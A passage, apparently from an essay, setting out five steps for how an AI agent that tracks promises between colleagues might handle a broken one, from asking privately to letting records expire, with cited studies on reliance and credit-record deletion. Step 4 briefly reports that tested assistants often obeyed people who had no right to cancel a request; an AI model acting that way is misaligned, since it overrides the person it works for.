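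1. **Ask the promisor privately.** The agent might write to Maya, "You told Tom he'd have the figures by noon. Has anything changed?" The case for asking first rests mainly on arithmetic, since a detector that is wrong about half its flags shouldn't send them to anyone else. The experiments on control also suggest avoiding signs of distrust, but they tested minimum payments, not messages.

2. **Look for reliance and harm.** If Tom needs the figures for a one o'clock meeting, the agent should let him know quickly that they may not arrive. If he has made no plans around them, it can usually drop the matter after one question. Bonalumi and colleagues found that people judge a broken promise more harshly when somebody was relying on it, so this step has some direct support. How much harm is too much is a matter of judgement, and the agent often has to ask Tom about his plans.

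3. **Hear the reason.** Maya needn't give details. The game experiments show that people cooperate more when they can tell a mistake from a deliberate refusal, and gig workers' experience shows what happens when software ignores excuses. Neither tells an agent which reasons are good enough. It can confirm an outage and stop sending reminders until the system is back, but it should pass anything less clear to Tom, with Maya's agreement.

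4. **Leave release and forgiveness to the promisee.** This step follows from what a promise is and not from any experiment. Developers still have to build it in explicitly, since the assistants that Wei and colleagues tested often obeyed people who had no right to cancel a request.

5. **Let old records lapse.** The agent could delete a promise once Maya has kept it or Tom has released her, and let an unmet one expire after, say, 30 days unless Tom asks to keep it open. The number is a guess. The evidence on wiping records is also not all favourable. In the United States, credit bureaus have to remove most personal bankruptcies after ten years, and the economist David Musto found in 2004 that lenders then gave these people more credit, which many of them later failed to repay. Lenders lose real information when a record disappears. Tom loses much less, because he knows Maya and will remember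 the failures that mattered to him. Both of them should know the expiry date from the start, so that Maya isn't left wondering, as Luna's employee might have, whether somebody will one day remind the agent of everything it had let pass.
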